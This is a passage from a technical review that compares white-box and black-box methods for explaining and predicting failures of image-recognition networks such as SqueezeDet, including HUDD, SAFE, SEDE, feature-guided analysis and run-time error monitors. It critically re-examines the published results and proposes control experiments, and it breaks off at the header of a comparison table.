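Research on other learners also gives reason to check whether a pattern's content matters. The activations here are privileged information, which a learner has during training but not afterwards. In *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014) gave image classifiers extra information about the training images, such as tags and bounding boxes. They found that this information can improve accuracy, and suggested that it shows the learner which examples are easy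 and which are hard. A decision pattern might likewise separate clear successes from narrow ones.

A later paper, *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024), re-examined two leading methods and traced most of the reported gains to other causes. In one simulated task, privileged information raised accuracy from 87% to 95% with 200 training examples. The gain fell to one percentage point with 1,000 examples and disappeared with 2,000.

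The second method, TRAM, trains part of a neural network with the privileged information and then reuses that part without it. When Provodin and colleagues replaced the information with zeros, the network performed just as well, so the benefit had come from the network's design. They also tried both methods on four real datasets, about online shopping, heart disease, asteroids, and smoking and drinking. Models that could use the privileged information directly were more accurate on all four, but neither method transferred that benefit well enough to clearly beat an ordinary network on any of them.

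These experiments used neural networks rather than rule learners, so they don't show that activations were useless to Kim and colleagues. But replacing the information with zeros is a simple way to check where a gain comes from, and the comparison of black-box and white-box rules includes no similar check.

A closer parallel to label augmentation is training an image classifier on finer labels than its task requires. For example, a classifier that must tell animals from vehicles can be trained on cats, dogs, cars and trucks, and its predictions added up for each group. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training on the finer labels improved accuracy for all ten of the two-group splits tested, by up to 2.78%. The benefit therefore didn't depend on a natural grouping. But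 the finer labels were always real classes, so this is not evidence that splitting a class arbitrarily would help.

Finer labels don't always help, though. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio et al., 2025) found that they tend to help when there are few training examples relative to the size of the network. With more data, training directly on the broad labels was often better. Finer labels never helped with a task like separating animals from vehicles, where the difference between a cat and a dog is irrelevant, but they consistently helped when each broad class mixed things that look different, such as cats with trucks and dogs with cars. The day-and-night example has this kind of grouping.

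Pirovano and colleagues also found that finer labels bring little or no advantage if a simple classifier can already separate the broad classes. The trees of Kim and colleagues fit this finding better than they fit an explanation based on support, because the white-box tree gained more where the black-box tree did worse. On the MCC, which accounts for both precision and coverage, the black-box trees scored about 0.39 and 0.29 in scenarios 1 and 3, where activations added nothing. They scored 0.06 and 0.16 in scenarios 2 and 4, where activations helped.

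A random split of the labels might have produced part of the gain in scenario 2. When a tree scores badly partly through bad luck, the next one will usually score better, even if the second method has no real advantage.

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence on random labels in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*. Before training networks to sort photographs of living things into 11 broad groups, they trained them on several kinds of finer labels. Random labels gave the worst results. Clusters of similar images worked better, especially when formed separately within each of the 11 groups, so the content of the labels made a large difference to those networks. The white-box method also splits each label separately, which should count in its favour, but a network learning to recognise images may respond to labels quite differently from a tree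 choosing among scene features.

### Experiments that would decide the question

Random splits of the same size would be the easiest control and would require no new images. In scenario 1, a tester could pick 388 of the correct training images and 91 of the incorrect ones at random, give them the labels that the patterns would have given, and learn the rules again. Repeating this 99 times would show how much the rules vary when the split is random. If the rule from the real pattern beat at least 95 of the 99 others, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

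For trees, a random split divides every difference *d* in the Gini index formula in fixed proportions. On average, this shrinks the reduction from every candidate split by the same factor, so the best split stays the best. Any consistent gain from random labels would therefore have to come from the weights, the stopping criteria, or the larger choice of final rules.

Even if the real patterns did better, the tester might not need the detector's activations, because black-box splits might lead to equally good rules. Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each box, so a tester could split the correct images by the lowest score in each image. The tester could also split the incorrect images into those with missed cars and those with false boxes. Both splits belong to the black-box method because they use only the detector's output and the true boxes.

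Features from a different network would also test whether the gain depends on knowing how SqueezeDet processes an image. Hong and colleagues made their clusters with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and not with the networks they were testing. A tester could split the correct and incorrect images in the same way. If this worked as well as SqueezeDet's own patterns, the gain would come from knowing more about the image, such as whether it contains a pedestrian. A carmaker could then get the same benefit without access to a supplier's detector.

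Each comparison should also give both searches the same budget. Either the black-box anchor search could start from 100 correct images, or the white-box search could start from 25 for each of its two labels. Both should choose their best rule from the same number of candidates.

The best way to test the role of support would be to vary it while keeping the scenario fixed. A decision tree trained on the neurons can produce several patterns for each label, and SqueezeDet's two other max-pooling layers could supply more. Learning rules from patterns with support of, say, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on the same 950 images would show whether the gain depends on support.

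## Does internal information help to explain failures?

Activations helped Kim and colleagues less when they looked for rules about failures. Black-box anchors gave the best failure rule in three of the four scenarios, and two white-box rules did no better than picking scenes at random. In a later comparison on six other networks, a method that does not use the tested network's internals also did better on causes of failure that the researchers had planted. On failures that arose naturally, the white-box method formed slightly purer groups but missed more of the causes.

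### Testing failure rules on new images

A detector that usually works produces few failures for a rule learner to train on. In scenario 4, there are only about 99 in the 950 training images. Failures may also have several unrelated causes, and a conjunction that describes failures from one cause misses failures from the others.

Kim and colleagues' failure rules had very low recall on the test images. For some rules it was zero, meaning that no failure in the test set satisfied the rule. Such a rule might be wrong, or it might describe scenes so unusual that 950 random draws contain none of them. We can't tell which from this test set.

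Kim and colleagues therefore tested each failure rule on 500 new images from the revised Scenic program. All of these images satisfy the rule, so the share on which the detector fails directly estimates the rule's precision. Because the images are new, a rule can't score well just by happening to fit the test set. The images can't be used to estimate the rule's recall, though, because they include no failures outside the rule.

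The table gives the share of new images on which SqueezeDet failed, with averages added.

| Method | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 34.7% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 10.4% | 27.8% |
| Tree, black-box | 70.3% | 41.8% | 50.6% | 37.5% | 50.1% |
| Tree, white-box | 73.0% | 44.9% | 49.4% | 9.9% | 44.3% |
| Anchor, black-box | 87.2% | 35.7% | 83.4% | 57.3% | 65.9% |
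| Anchor, white-box | 67.4% | 42.2% | 36.5% | 17.6% | 40.9% |

In scenarios 1, 3 and 4, the black-box anchor raised the failure rate by an average of 48 percentage points (which Kim and colleagues write as "48%"). Failures became 2.5 times as common in scenario 1, 2.2 times in scenario 3 and 5.5 times in scenario 4.

Anchors learned with activations did worse in the same three scenarios, by about 20, 47 and 40 points. With 500 images per rule, the standard error of such a difference is about three points, so chance variation in the new images can't explain these results. For trees, activations made almost no difference in scenarios 1 to 3, with all changes within about one standard error. In scenario 4, the tree's failure rate fell from 37.5% to 9.9% with activations.

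The white-box tree scores highest in scenario 2, but it leads the white-box anchor by only 2.7 points and the black-box tree by 3.1. Another 500 images could easily change the order.

Two white-box rules, the anchor in scenario 3 and the tree in scenario 4, scored slightly below the base rate. Both gaps are well within sampling error, so these rules probably contain no information about failures. Kim and colleagues attribute these low scores to the low support of the patterns for incorrect detections, but the individual scenarios fit that explanation poorly.

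The comparison leaves out how many failures each rule covers. In scenario 1, the white-box anchor might cover far more failures than the black-box one, so a tester might prefer it despite its lower precision. Higher coverage wouldn't justify choosing a rule whose precision equals the base rate.

### What an engineer learns from the rules

Kim and colleagues print the best failure rule for each scenario. The cars are numbered in the order the program creates them.

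| Scenario | Conditions for failure | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x coordinate at most −200.76, distance at most 8.84 m, model Pranger | Anchor, black-box |
| 2 | 7:30 or later, any weather except "neutral", first car nearer than 11.3 m | Tree, white-box |
| 3 | "Neutral" weather, 8:00 or earlier, first car's heading at most 218.08 degrees, third car's red value at most 95 | Anchor, black-box |
| 4 | First car a Patriot, second a Ninef, third a Baller, with limits on the first car's green and blue values and the third car's red value | Anchor, black-box |

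According to the first two rules, SqueezeDet has trouble with near cars, which Kim and colleagues call counter-intuitive. As with the rules for correct detections, the detector may be reporting these cars twice rather than missing them, so the engineer should look at the boxes before deciding what to fix.

Vehicle size also seems to matter. The best rule for correct detections in scenario 4 lists the game's eight smallest vehicle models, which include neither the Pranger nor the Patriot. An engineer could suspect that large vehicles close to the camera cause failures and add more of them to the training set.

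Kim and colleagues chose that location for its morning glare, and the third rule fits this because it limits the time to the first two of the program's twelve hours. The condition on the third car's paint is harder to connect with glare and may be a coincidence in the training data.

Each anchor covers only a small share of the failures. If the game draws weather, hour and colour uniformly, the rule in scenario 3 applies to about 0.3% of scenes, or three images in 950, and covers less than 1% of failures. The rule in scenario 1 applies to only one of more than a dozen models, so it can cover at most about a fifth of the failures.

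Kim and colleagues report much higher figures, from 69.2% to 95.6%, for the share of the original feature space that these rules cover. These figures can't be shares of scenes, because the figure for scenario 3 is 89.8% even though the condition on the hour by itself excludes five sixths of the scenes.

The narrow rules may still contain a broader one. By the earlier calculation from the rule for correct detections, SqueezeDet fails on roughly a fifth of the scenes in scenario 4 in which the nearest car is not one of the eight small models. It fails on 57.3% of the scenes that meet all six of the anchor's conditions, so something beyond size must add to the failures. It could be the Patriot in particular or any of the other five conditions. Dropping each condition in turn and rendering 500 images for each version, 3,000 in total, would show which conditions matter.

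### Two ways to group failures

If failures have several causes, it may help to group them first and then explain each group separately. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg have developed a white-box and a black-box method for this. Both sort the images on which a network failed into clusters of similar images. An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and works out what they share. For a network that monitors car seats, one cluster might contain child seats with a bag in them.

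The white-box method is called HUDD, short for Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs (deep neural networks). It rests on the idea that failures with the same cause should depend on the same neurons. To measure this, HUDD uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which runs an image through the network and then traces the output backwards. Each neuron passes its relevance to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. In the simplest version, neuron *j* in one layer receives

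*R*<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*a*<sub>*j*</sub>*w*<sub>*jk*</sub> / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*w*<sub>*ik*</sub>) *R*<sub>*k*</sub>

from the neurons *k* in the next layer, where *a* is a neuron's activation and *w* is the weight of a connection. If a neuron with relevance 1 received 0.6 of its input from one neuron and 0.2 from another, they get relevances of 0.75 and 0.25.

The relevance scores for one layer form a heatmap. At the input, it shows which pixels influenced the output most. Inner layers have heatmaps too, and the one for the eighth layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, contains 169 × 256 scores. HUDD puts the scores on a common scale and measures how far apart two images *a* and *b* are at that layer:

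*d*(*a*, *b*) = √(Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> (*H*<sub>*a*</sub>[*i*, *j*] − *H*<sub>*b*</sub>[*i*, *j*])²).

Clustering starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges clusters. HUDD picks the number of clusters beyond which adding more would not make them much tighter. It repeats this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

The black-box alternative is SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction). Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues explain in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) that companies often buy networks they can't modify, and that adding relevance propagation to an existing network can be difficult. HUDD's distances may also be noisy, because only a few neurons matter for a given failure and the rest add many tiny differences.

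SAFE passes each failing image to VGG-16, a separate network already trained to recognise everyday objects in photographs. It records 512 numbers from one of that network's late layers as a description of the image, then compresses them to 256. The DBSCAN algorithm then clusters the images. It treats an image with enough neighbours within a set distance as a core point, puts core points within that distance of each other in the same cluster, and discards isolated images as noise. In an example with 1,580 failures of a network that classifies head positions, SAFE found 20 clusters, including one in which the turned head hid an eye.

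In their first comparison, Attaoui and colleagues used simulated images, so they knew the parameters behind each one. They measured the share of clusters in which at least one parameter varied at least 90% less than it did across all failures. For a network that detects closed eyes, this was true of 100% of SAFE's clusters and 29% of HUDD's. The gap was much smaller for gaze direction (100% against 93%), head position (90% against 82%) and facial landmarks (90% against 85%).

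Small clusters have an advantage on this measure, because a few images can easily have similar values for one parameter by chance. SAFE divided the closed-eye failures into 26 clusters, while HUDD divided them into 14. The two methods also use different clustering algorithms, so the comparison can't show whether SAFE's features or its clustering made the difference.

### A test of 99 combinations

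*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2024) separated these choices. It took features from 11 sources: HUDD's inner-layer heatmaps, heatmaps of the input pixels, an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images and restore them), and four external networks, each with and without further training on the subject's images. Combining each source with three clustering algorithms and three ways of handling the number of features gave 99 pipelines.

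The six networks were for gaze direction, closed eyes, head position, occupied rear seats, steering angle and the position of other cars. The last network is the closest to SqueezeDet. Attaoui and colleagues took images that each network handled correctly and altered them until it failed, so that they knew the cause. They used noise, blur, darkness and rescaling for all six networks. They also drew hands, masks, sunglasses and eyeglasses on the faces for head position, and added everyday objects for rear seats. They then mixed these images with ordinary failures.

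A cluster's purity is the largest share of its images that have the same planted cause. Coverage is the share of planted causes that are present in at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster. Attaoui and colleagues ignored clusters with no altered images because those presumably reflected ordinary failures.

The best results came from UMAP, which compresses the features while keeping similar images close together, followed by DBSCAN. The table compares feature sources using these same two steps, with figures averaged over the six subjects.

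| Source of features | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (external) | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| VGG-16 (external) | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Inception-V3 (external) | 90.7% | 100% |
| Xception (external) | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| HUDD, heatmap of an inner layer | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| Autoencoder | 62.9% | 54.6% |
| Heatmap of the input pixels | 60.4% | 65.0% |
| ResNet-50, further trained on the subject's images | 44.9% | 35.8% |

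Across all 18 heatmap pipelines, purity ranged from 42.8% to 63.1% and coverage from 4.2% to 76.7%. Heatmaps also did worse with the clustering algorithm that worked well for SAFE, so HUDD's original algorithm can't be the main reason for its weaker results. For the car-position network, HUDD's best pipeline matched VGG-16's coverage of 100%, but its purity was 53.9%, compared with 96.6% for VGG-16.

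Attaoui and colleagues also report effect sizes as Â<sub>12</sub>, the chance that a randomly chosen pipeline from one group beats a randomly chosen pipeline from another, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and they treat anything above 0.71 as large. External networks without further training scored 0.80 on purity against the group containing heatmaps and autoencoders, and the external networks combined with UMAP scored 0.91 on coverage against the same group.

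The VGG-16 pipeline achieved high purity but produced 174 clusters for the 28 planted causes it covered, about six per cause. Small clusters are more likely to be pure, and three quarters of these had at most 13 images. With K-means, a simpler clustering algorithm, the VGG-16 features gave only 19 clusters with a purity of 93.2%, but these covered just 17 of the 29 causes. Attaoui and colleagues consider the extra clusters acceptable because an engineer can look through each one quickly. In an earlier user study, they found that five images per cluster were enough to identify the cause.

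### Rare causes

If one cause accounted for a third of the failures, an engineer would probably notice it without clustering. Attaoui and colleagues therefore created ten more sets of failures for each subject, in which the number of images per cause varied at random. They called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than 18% of the images in its set.

The VGG-16 pipeline with UMAP and DBSCAN covered 85% of the infrequent causes, with an average purity of 94%. For frequent causes, both figures were 100%. Inception-V3 reached 82% and 91% for the infrequent causes. With K-means after UMAP, VGG-16 covered only 46% of the infrequent causes, because K-means tends to spread a small group of images over larger clusters. No pipeline did well when a cause accounted for less than 5% of the failures.

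The main analysis of rare causes leaves out the heatmap pipelines because none had reached 90% purity or coverage. But Attaoui and colleagues do report heatmap results on these sets for three of the networks, combining frequent and infrequent causes. HUDD's best pipeline had 85% purity and 68% coverage, compared with 97% and 93% for VGG-16.

That part of the paper is inconsistent with its appendix. For the same three networks and the original planted causes, it lists HUDD's best pipeline at 99% purity, but the appendix lists 58.7% to 69.6%. If the higher figure is right, HUDD's disadvantage in purity almost disappears when all causes are equally common. The external networks lead in both versions, but the size of their lead is uncertain.

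### Did the planted causes favour SAFE?

Of the 29 planted causes, 24 change the whole image through noise, blur, darkness or rescaling. An external network can recognise a blurred photograph whatever it shows, but a heatmap depends on which parts of the image influenced the output. Attaoui and colleagues point out that two blurred faces may have shadows in different places, so different pixels cause the wrong answer and HUDD puts the two images in separate groups.

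The results for further training support this. Attaoui and colleagues trained the external networks on each subject's ordinary images, which should have made their features more relevant to the task. Purity fell below 45% in every case. The networks had apparently learned features specific to faces and seats and lost the general features that reveal blur or darkness. Features can therefore score well on this test by describing how an image looks, even if they have little to do with how the tested network processes it.

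But this can't be the whole explanation, because half of the causes for head position were local, such as a hand or a mask, and heatmaps should have done better there. HUDD's purity for head position was 68.3%, slightly lower than its 69.6% for gaze direction, where every cause affected the whole image. VGG-16 scored at least 99% on both.

Natural failures are a fairer test of HUDD. For the three networks with known simulator settings, Attaoui and colleagues listed conditions that probably made an image difficult, such as a gaze angle close to the border between two classes. They clustered the original failures that met at least one condition. HUDD with UMAP and DBSCAN had the highest purity of all 99 pipelines (92%, compared with 87% for VGG-16), but its coverage was 91%, compared with 100% for VGG-16. Attaoui and colleagues still recommend VGG-16, because finding every cause matters more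 than purity for safety.

The evidence from natural failures is weaker, partly because the researchers had to assume what caused them. An image could also meet several conditions at once, which makes high purity easier to reach. Even so, the heatmaps improved most where one would expect, for images near a class border. Such an image may look ordinary but be difficult because of how the network divides up its inputs.

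SAFE treats only the network under test as a black box, and it relies heavily on the activations of another network. The results therefore show that the activations used to explain failures needn't come from the network that failed. They don't show that internal activations are useless for this purpose. A carmaker without access to its detector's internals could use SAFE on any failing images it had collected.

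### From clusters back to rules

The engineer still has to put the cause of the failures in each cluster into words. A more basic weakness is that HUDD and SAFE analyze only failures. If every face in a cluster is tilted, the engineer doesn't know whether tilted faces are less common among the images the network got right.

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems with a method called SEDE. It turns HUDD's clusters into rules about simulator settings, even when the failing images are real photographs with no recorded settings.

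SEDE first clusters the real failures with HUDD. For each cluster, a genetic algorithm then searches for simulator settings that produce similar images by repeatedly recombining and altering the best settings found so far. SEDE measures the distance between a simulated image's heatmap and that of the cluster's most central image. The simulated image belongs to the cluster if this distance is no greater than the distance from the central image to the cluster's farthest member.

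SEDE searches in three stages. It first looks for varied images that belong to the cluster, then for images close to these on which the network fails. Finally, for each failure, it looks for the most similar image that the network handles correctly. The resulting images fall on both sides of the boundary between failure and correct behavior, which makes them much more informative for a rule learner than failures alone.

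The rule learner, PART, builds a partial decision tree, turns the leaf that covers the most cases into a rule, removes those cases and starts again. In one example, the network fails if the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees to one side. It succeeds if the angle is below 13.34 degrees. Between these limits, it fails if the head is tilted by more than 60 degrees and turned by more than 30.

Comparing failures with near misses can make PART leave out a condition that they share. If all the failures in a cluster show someone looking up, for example, the most similar successes will too, so looking up doesn't distinguish them. SEDE therefore adds the range of every parameter that PART didn't use, calculated from the failing images. This restores the missing condition, but it may also add ranges unrelated to the failure.

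Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on two networks for head position and one for facial landmarks, whose failures HUDD had divided into 31 clusters. In the regions that the rules marked as unsafe, the largest drop in accuracy was 80%. The largest gain from retraining on new images from these regions was 18 percentage points. The two head-position networks had a lot of room to improve, since they were right on only about 51% of the real test images, all of which showed the same person.

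The searches are slow. The three stages took 80 hours on average with a simulator that needs 20 seconds per image, and 400 hours with a more realistic one that needs 100 seconds.

Kim and colleagues' scenes came with their settings, so a tester could use a shorter version of SEDE on them. Fahmy and colleagues suggest clustering simulated failures with HUDD and learning rules directly for each cluster, using the search to generate more examples when failures are scarce. In scenario 4, where the learner has only about 99 failures, the search could supply more. Clustering would also allow for more than two kinds of failure, whereas label augmentation with a single pattern divides failures into just two groups.

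It isn't clear how much SEDE gains from its white-box part. Fahmy and colleagues compare it with HUDD and with random images, but the near misses it generates might be just as useful with SAFE's clusters. Attaoui and colleagues propose combining SEDE with their VGG-16 pipeline. SEDE also uses heatmaps to steer its search, so a fully black-box version would have to use distances in VGG-16's features for the search too. Running both versions on the same failures would show whether the tested network's internals lead to better rules.

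## Do rules read from activations hold on new data?

White-box methods assume that images with similar activations have something in common. This is useful only if it also holds for images outside the training data. Tools that learn rules over neurons usually keep only those without exceptions in the training data, so these rules start with a precision of 100%. On new images, average precision stayed above 99% for rules that recognise a network's own classes, but fell to about 75% for rules that recognise features of runway and street scenes. In a test on a large image-and-text model, precision fell to the base rate.

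### Reading scene features from neurons

Feature-guided analysis uses neurons to tell whether an image contains a named feature, such as a pedestrian or a shadow on a runway. Gopinath and colleagues describe it as an application of Prophecy in which the post-condition is a scene feature instead of a predicted class. Its rules predict scene features from neuron activations, whereas the rules of Kim and colleagues use scene features such as distance to predict how the network will perform.

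*Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that, as with decision patterns, trains a decision tree on the outputs of neurons in a chosen layer. Here the tree separates images with the feature from those without it. One path through the tree might give the rule that the feature is present if neuron 15 outputs at most 0.68 and neuron 9 at most 0.34. Of the rules without exceptions, the method selects the one that covers the most training images.

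These rules could add information missing from a feature vector, such as whether a stray pedestrian appears in one of Kim and colleagues' images. If SqueezeDet's activations reliably indicate pedestrians, a tester could label a few hundred images by hand, learn a rule from them and use it to label the rest.

The first experiments, in 2023, used two networks. TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line from runway images, and YOLOv4-Tiny detects objects in street scenes. The researchers had 450 labelled images for TaxiNet and 4,000 for YOLOv4-Tiny. They learned rules from half of each set and tested them on the other half. The rules averaged 77% precision and 62% recall for TaxiNet, and 74% precision and 32% recall for YOLOv4-Tiny.

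The rules behind the TaxiNet average varied widely in accuracy. The rule for "shadow present" was right on every test image it covered, while the rule for an aircraft on the centre line was right on only 13.5% of the images it covered. The rule for "no skid marks" was never right. Formica and colleagues point out that only five training images satisfied it, so its perfect training score was very weak evidence that it would hold on new images.

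For the driving features, a precision of 74% could be no better than the base rate if the features are common. This can be checked without knowing the base rates, because each feature has one rule for "present" and one for "absent", and their base rates must add up to 100%. For pedestrians, the precisions are 70% and 77%, a total of 147%, so together the rules beat their base rates by 47 percentage points. Over all four driving features, the average gain is about 24 points per rule. The rules therefore contain information about the scene, although they are wrong on about a quarter of the images they cover.

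### A replication on easier tasks

Formica and colleagues wanted to rerun these experiments but couldn't. TaxiNet belongs to Boeing, which does not make the benchmark public. The original team had trained its own version of YOLOv4-Tiny but didn't share the network or training settings, or disclose which 4,000 of the dataset's 93,000 images it used. Its code wasn't public either. Formica and colleagues wrote a new implementation based on Prophecy and applied it to two other image collections, MNIST's handwritten digits and microscope images of three types of lymphoma.

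The table compares the averages on test images.

| Network's task | Precision | Recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway position (TaxiNet) | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| Street objects (YOLOv4-Tiny) | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma types | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |

Precision is far higher in the new experiments, and Formica and colleagues conclude that the method is mature. However, the tasks are much easier. The original experiments used some features that were close to the network's output, such as the aircraft's position or the presence of a vehicle, and others that were not, such as a shadow on the runway or whether a vehicle was parked. In the replication, every feature is either one of the network's own classes, such as "the digit 3", or a group of classes, such as the digits 1, 4 and 7, which all contain a straight line, so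 a network that classifies digits well must carry this information in its last layers.

Six of the ten rules for single digits begin with a condition on that digit's own score in the network's final layer. The rule for 3, for example, first requires the score for 3 to be above 7. Applying this rule mostly means accepting the network's answer when the score is high, so its precision is weak evidence of whether neurons can reveal anything else.

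The choice of data also helped. Each of the 374 images in the lymphoma collection has a known diagnosis, but the 514,624 small patches that the researchers cut from them do not. The researchers kept only the patches that a network of the same published design classified with a score above 95%, which was 86% of them. This removed the uncertain cases, on which a rule is most likely to fail.

For both collections, they also removed misclassified images from the training data before learning the rules. This probably mattered less. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues kept the misclassified images in a later paper, *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026), and the average precision for digits was still 99.7%. The network misclassified at most 4% of the images anyway.

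The digit dataset was also much larger, with about 6,000 training images of each digit, while the TaxiNet rules came from 225 images in total. A rule that fits thousands of images without exception is much less likely to do so by luck.

Recall depended heavily on the network. On the digits, Formica and colleagues obtained an average recall of 60%, 76% and 82% from three networks, with precision above 99% each time. When they retrained one design on different parts of the same data, recall ranged from 75% to 85%. For a lymphoma network, the range was 67% to 90%. An engineer who retrains a detector should therefore expect to learn and measure the rules again, even if the detector's accuracy hardly changes.

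The researchers also learned rules for all 375 groups of two to four digits, using the digit network with the highest recall. The rule for "0 or 6" found 98% of its images, and the one for "1 or 6" found 94%. The rule for the four round digits (0, 6, 8 and 9) found only 71%. A feature that a person sees as single doesn't necessarily correspond to a single region in the network's activations.

### Joining several rules

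A single path through a tree often misses many images with the feature because other paths lead to the same answer. The 2026 paper by Formica and colleagues therefore joins several rules with "or", so an image only has to satisfy one of them.

All the parts come from different leaves of the same tree, so no image can satisfy two of them. Their recalls therefore simply add up:

recall(*R*<sub>1</sub> or … or *R*<sub>*n*</sub>) = recall(*R*<sub>1</sub>) + … + recall(*R*<sub>*n*</sub>).

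Precision becomes a weighted average. If *m*<sub>*i*</sub> images satisfy rule *i*, and its precision is *P*<sub>*i*</sub>, the joint precision is

(*m*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>1</sub> + … + *m*<sub>*n*</sub>*P*<sub>*n*</sub>) / (*m*<sub>1</sub> + … + *m*<sub>*n*</sub>).

Adding a rule cannot lower recall, but it lowers precision if the new rule is less precise than the ones before it. Later rules are likely to be less precise because the method starts with the rules that cover the most training images, so later ones are based on fewer images.

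Formica and colleagues recommend joining the ten broadest rules. On the digits, this raised average recall on test images from 59.6% to 85.3%, while precision fell from 99.7% to 98.8%. For the lymphoma network, recall rose from 53.9% to 84.7%, and precision fell from 99.6% to 98.9%.

They call the loss of precision negligible, and for many purposes it is. The averages imply that the nine rules added for each digit feature have a joint precision of about 97%. However, the number of images the rule wrongly includes rises about sixfold, which could matter if each one means trusting a wrong answer. In a second network that already had high recall, precision for one lymphoma type fell from 99.6% to 93.5%.

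Joint rules are also hard to read. A digit rule has about 20 conditions on average, and ten joined rules have nearly 200. Joining enough rules to cover 95% of the training images with the feature raised the average to 780 conditions.

Joining patterns with "or" could still help the method of Kim and colleagues, because nobody has to read its patterns. Their single pattern for incorrect detections covered only a small share of the failures. Several joined patterns would cover more, if they also held on new images.

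### More neurons than images

Predicting whether a network is correct is harder than predicting a class, because the network's activations may not show when it is wrong. Gopinath and colleagues tried to learn rules for predicting correctness from the activations of CLIP, an image-and-text network. CLIP classified 5,173 photographs of cars and trucks by choosing the best-fitting caption, and was right on 98.1% of them. The researchers took all 97 errors and 400 correct cases, and recorded the 263,168 activations of one middle layer for each image.

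Prophecy found a six-condition rule for correct answers, with each condition on a different neuron. The rule's published recall, precision and number of supporting images are enough to calculate the underlying counts.

| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 300 | 100 |
| Incorrect answers | 48 | 49 |
| Correct answers that satisfy the rule | 277 | 69 |
| Incorrect answers that satisfy the rule | 0 | 34 |
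| Precision of the rule | 100% | 67.0% |
| Base rate | 86.2% | 67.1% |

On the test images, the rule is slightly less precise than the base rate. It covers 69% of the correct answers and 69% of the incorrect ones, so it doesn't help an engineer predict whether an answer is correct. The rule for incorrect answers does little better. It covers 11 test images, including four errors, while 11 images picked at random would include between three and four errors on average. The test results don't support the claim by Gopinath and colleagues that these rules show potential for capturing the logic behind the model's behaviour.

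Chance can explain the perfect training score. The rule's six conditions excluded all 48 incorrect images and 23 correct ones, an average of eight incorrect and about four correct images per condition. Suppose that no neuron's output were related to correctness. For a given neuron, the probability that exactly eight of the 12 training images with the highest outputs are incorrect would be about 1 in 44,000. The same is true of the 12 images with the lowest outputs. The 263,168 neurons give over half a million such groups of 12 images, so about 12 unrelated neurons would still supply a suitable condition.

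The tree then searches the whole layer again for its second condition, and again for its third. Each search is likely to find a condition that fits the training images only by coincidence. Such a coincidence would be very unlikely in a layer of 32 neurons, like the one in Prophecy's digit demonstration, because there would be only 64 chances for it to occur. This helps explain why one of the digit rules kept a precision of 95% on new images.

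The YOLOv4-Tiny rules came from an even larger layer, with 798,720 neurons, and 2,000 training images. They lost precision on new data but remained somewhat informative. Having more examples probably helped. The target probably helped too, because a detector must represent vehicles and pedestrians to do its job, but its training doesn't require it to represent its own mistakes.

Gopinath and colleagues also split the labels by vehicle, into car right, car wrong, truck right and truck wrong. The rule for "car right" reached a precision of 59% on test images, well above the base rate of 34%. But most of that gain could come from recognising cars. CLIP was right on 50 of the 71 test images of cars, so a rule that selected exactly the images of cars would have reached 70%. The rule for "truck right" also reached 59%, while selecting exactly the images of trucks would have given 64%.

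Kim and colleagues' patterns could have the same weakness, because they also came from a tree trained on many neurons and at most 950 images per scenario. It would do less damage, though, because their final rules contain no neurons and were tested on other images. A pattern that fitted the training images by chance would split the labels more or less at random. The tester can check for this by seeing whether the patterns still match the right labels on the 950 test images.

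### Warning of errors at run time

Other tools use a network's internals to judge each answer as the network produces it, but don't give the engineer a rule to read. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compared three such tools on 29 small networks for tabular data and one image classifier.

SelfChecker relies on the observation that a network sometimes reaches the right answer in an inner layer and then changes it. For each layer and class, SelfChecker estimates the distribution of the training examples' activations. For a new image, it finds the class that fits best at each layer and raises an alarm if that class differs from the network's answer in most of the selected layers.

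Prophecy learns a tree at each layer that predicts whether the answer is right, then takes the majority. A tie counts as a warning.

DeepInfer, from *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024), uses the weights instead of the activations. It starts with a condition on the output, such as a score of at least 0.95, and works backwards through the layers to obtain a condition on each input feature. Layers have different numbers of neurons, so the calculation can't be reversed exactly, and DeepInfer uses a least-squares approximation. It then counts how often a new case violates these conditions and compares the count with what is normal for validation data.

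Pinconschi and colleagues score the tools on the MCC, where guessing scores 0. They conclude that DeepInfer did best on average, but their detailed counts suggest otherwise, because two columns appear to be swapped.

The image classifier was wrong on 1,955 of 10,000 test images, so the errors that a tool catches and the errors that it misses should add up to 1,955. For DeepInfer, the table lists 3,938 caught and 463 missed, which makes 4,401. But the 463 missed errors and the 1,492 listed false alarms do add up to 1,955. The same happens in every row for DeepInfer and Prophecy, so the table almost certainly swaps the counts of true and false alarms for these tools. The next table gives the published scores and the scores after swapping the counts back.

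| Tool | Tabular average, published | Tabular average, corrected | Images, published | Images, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
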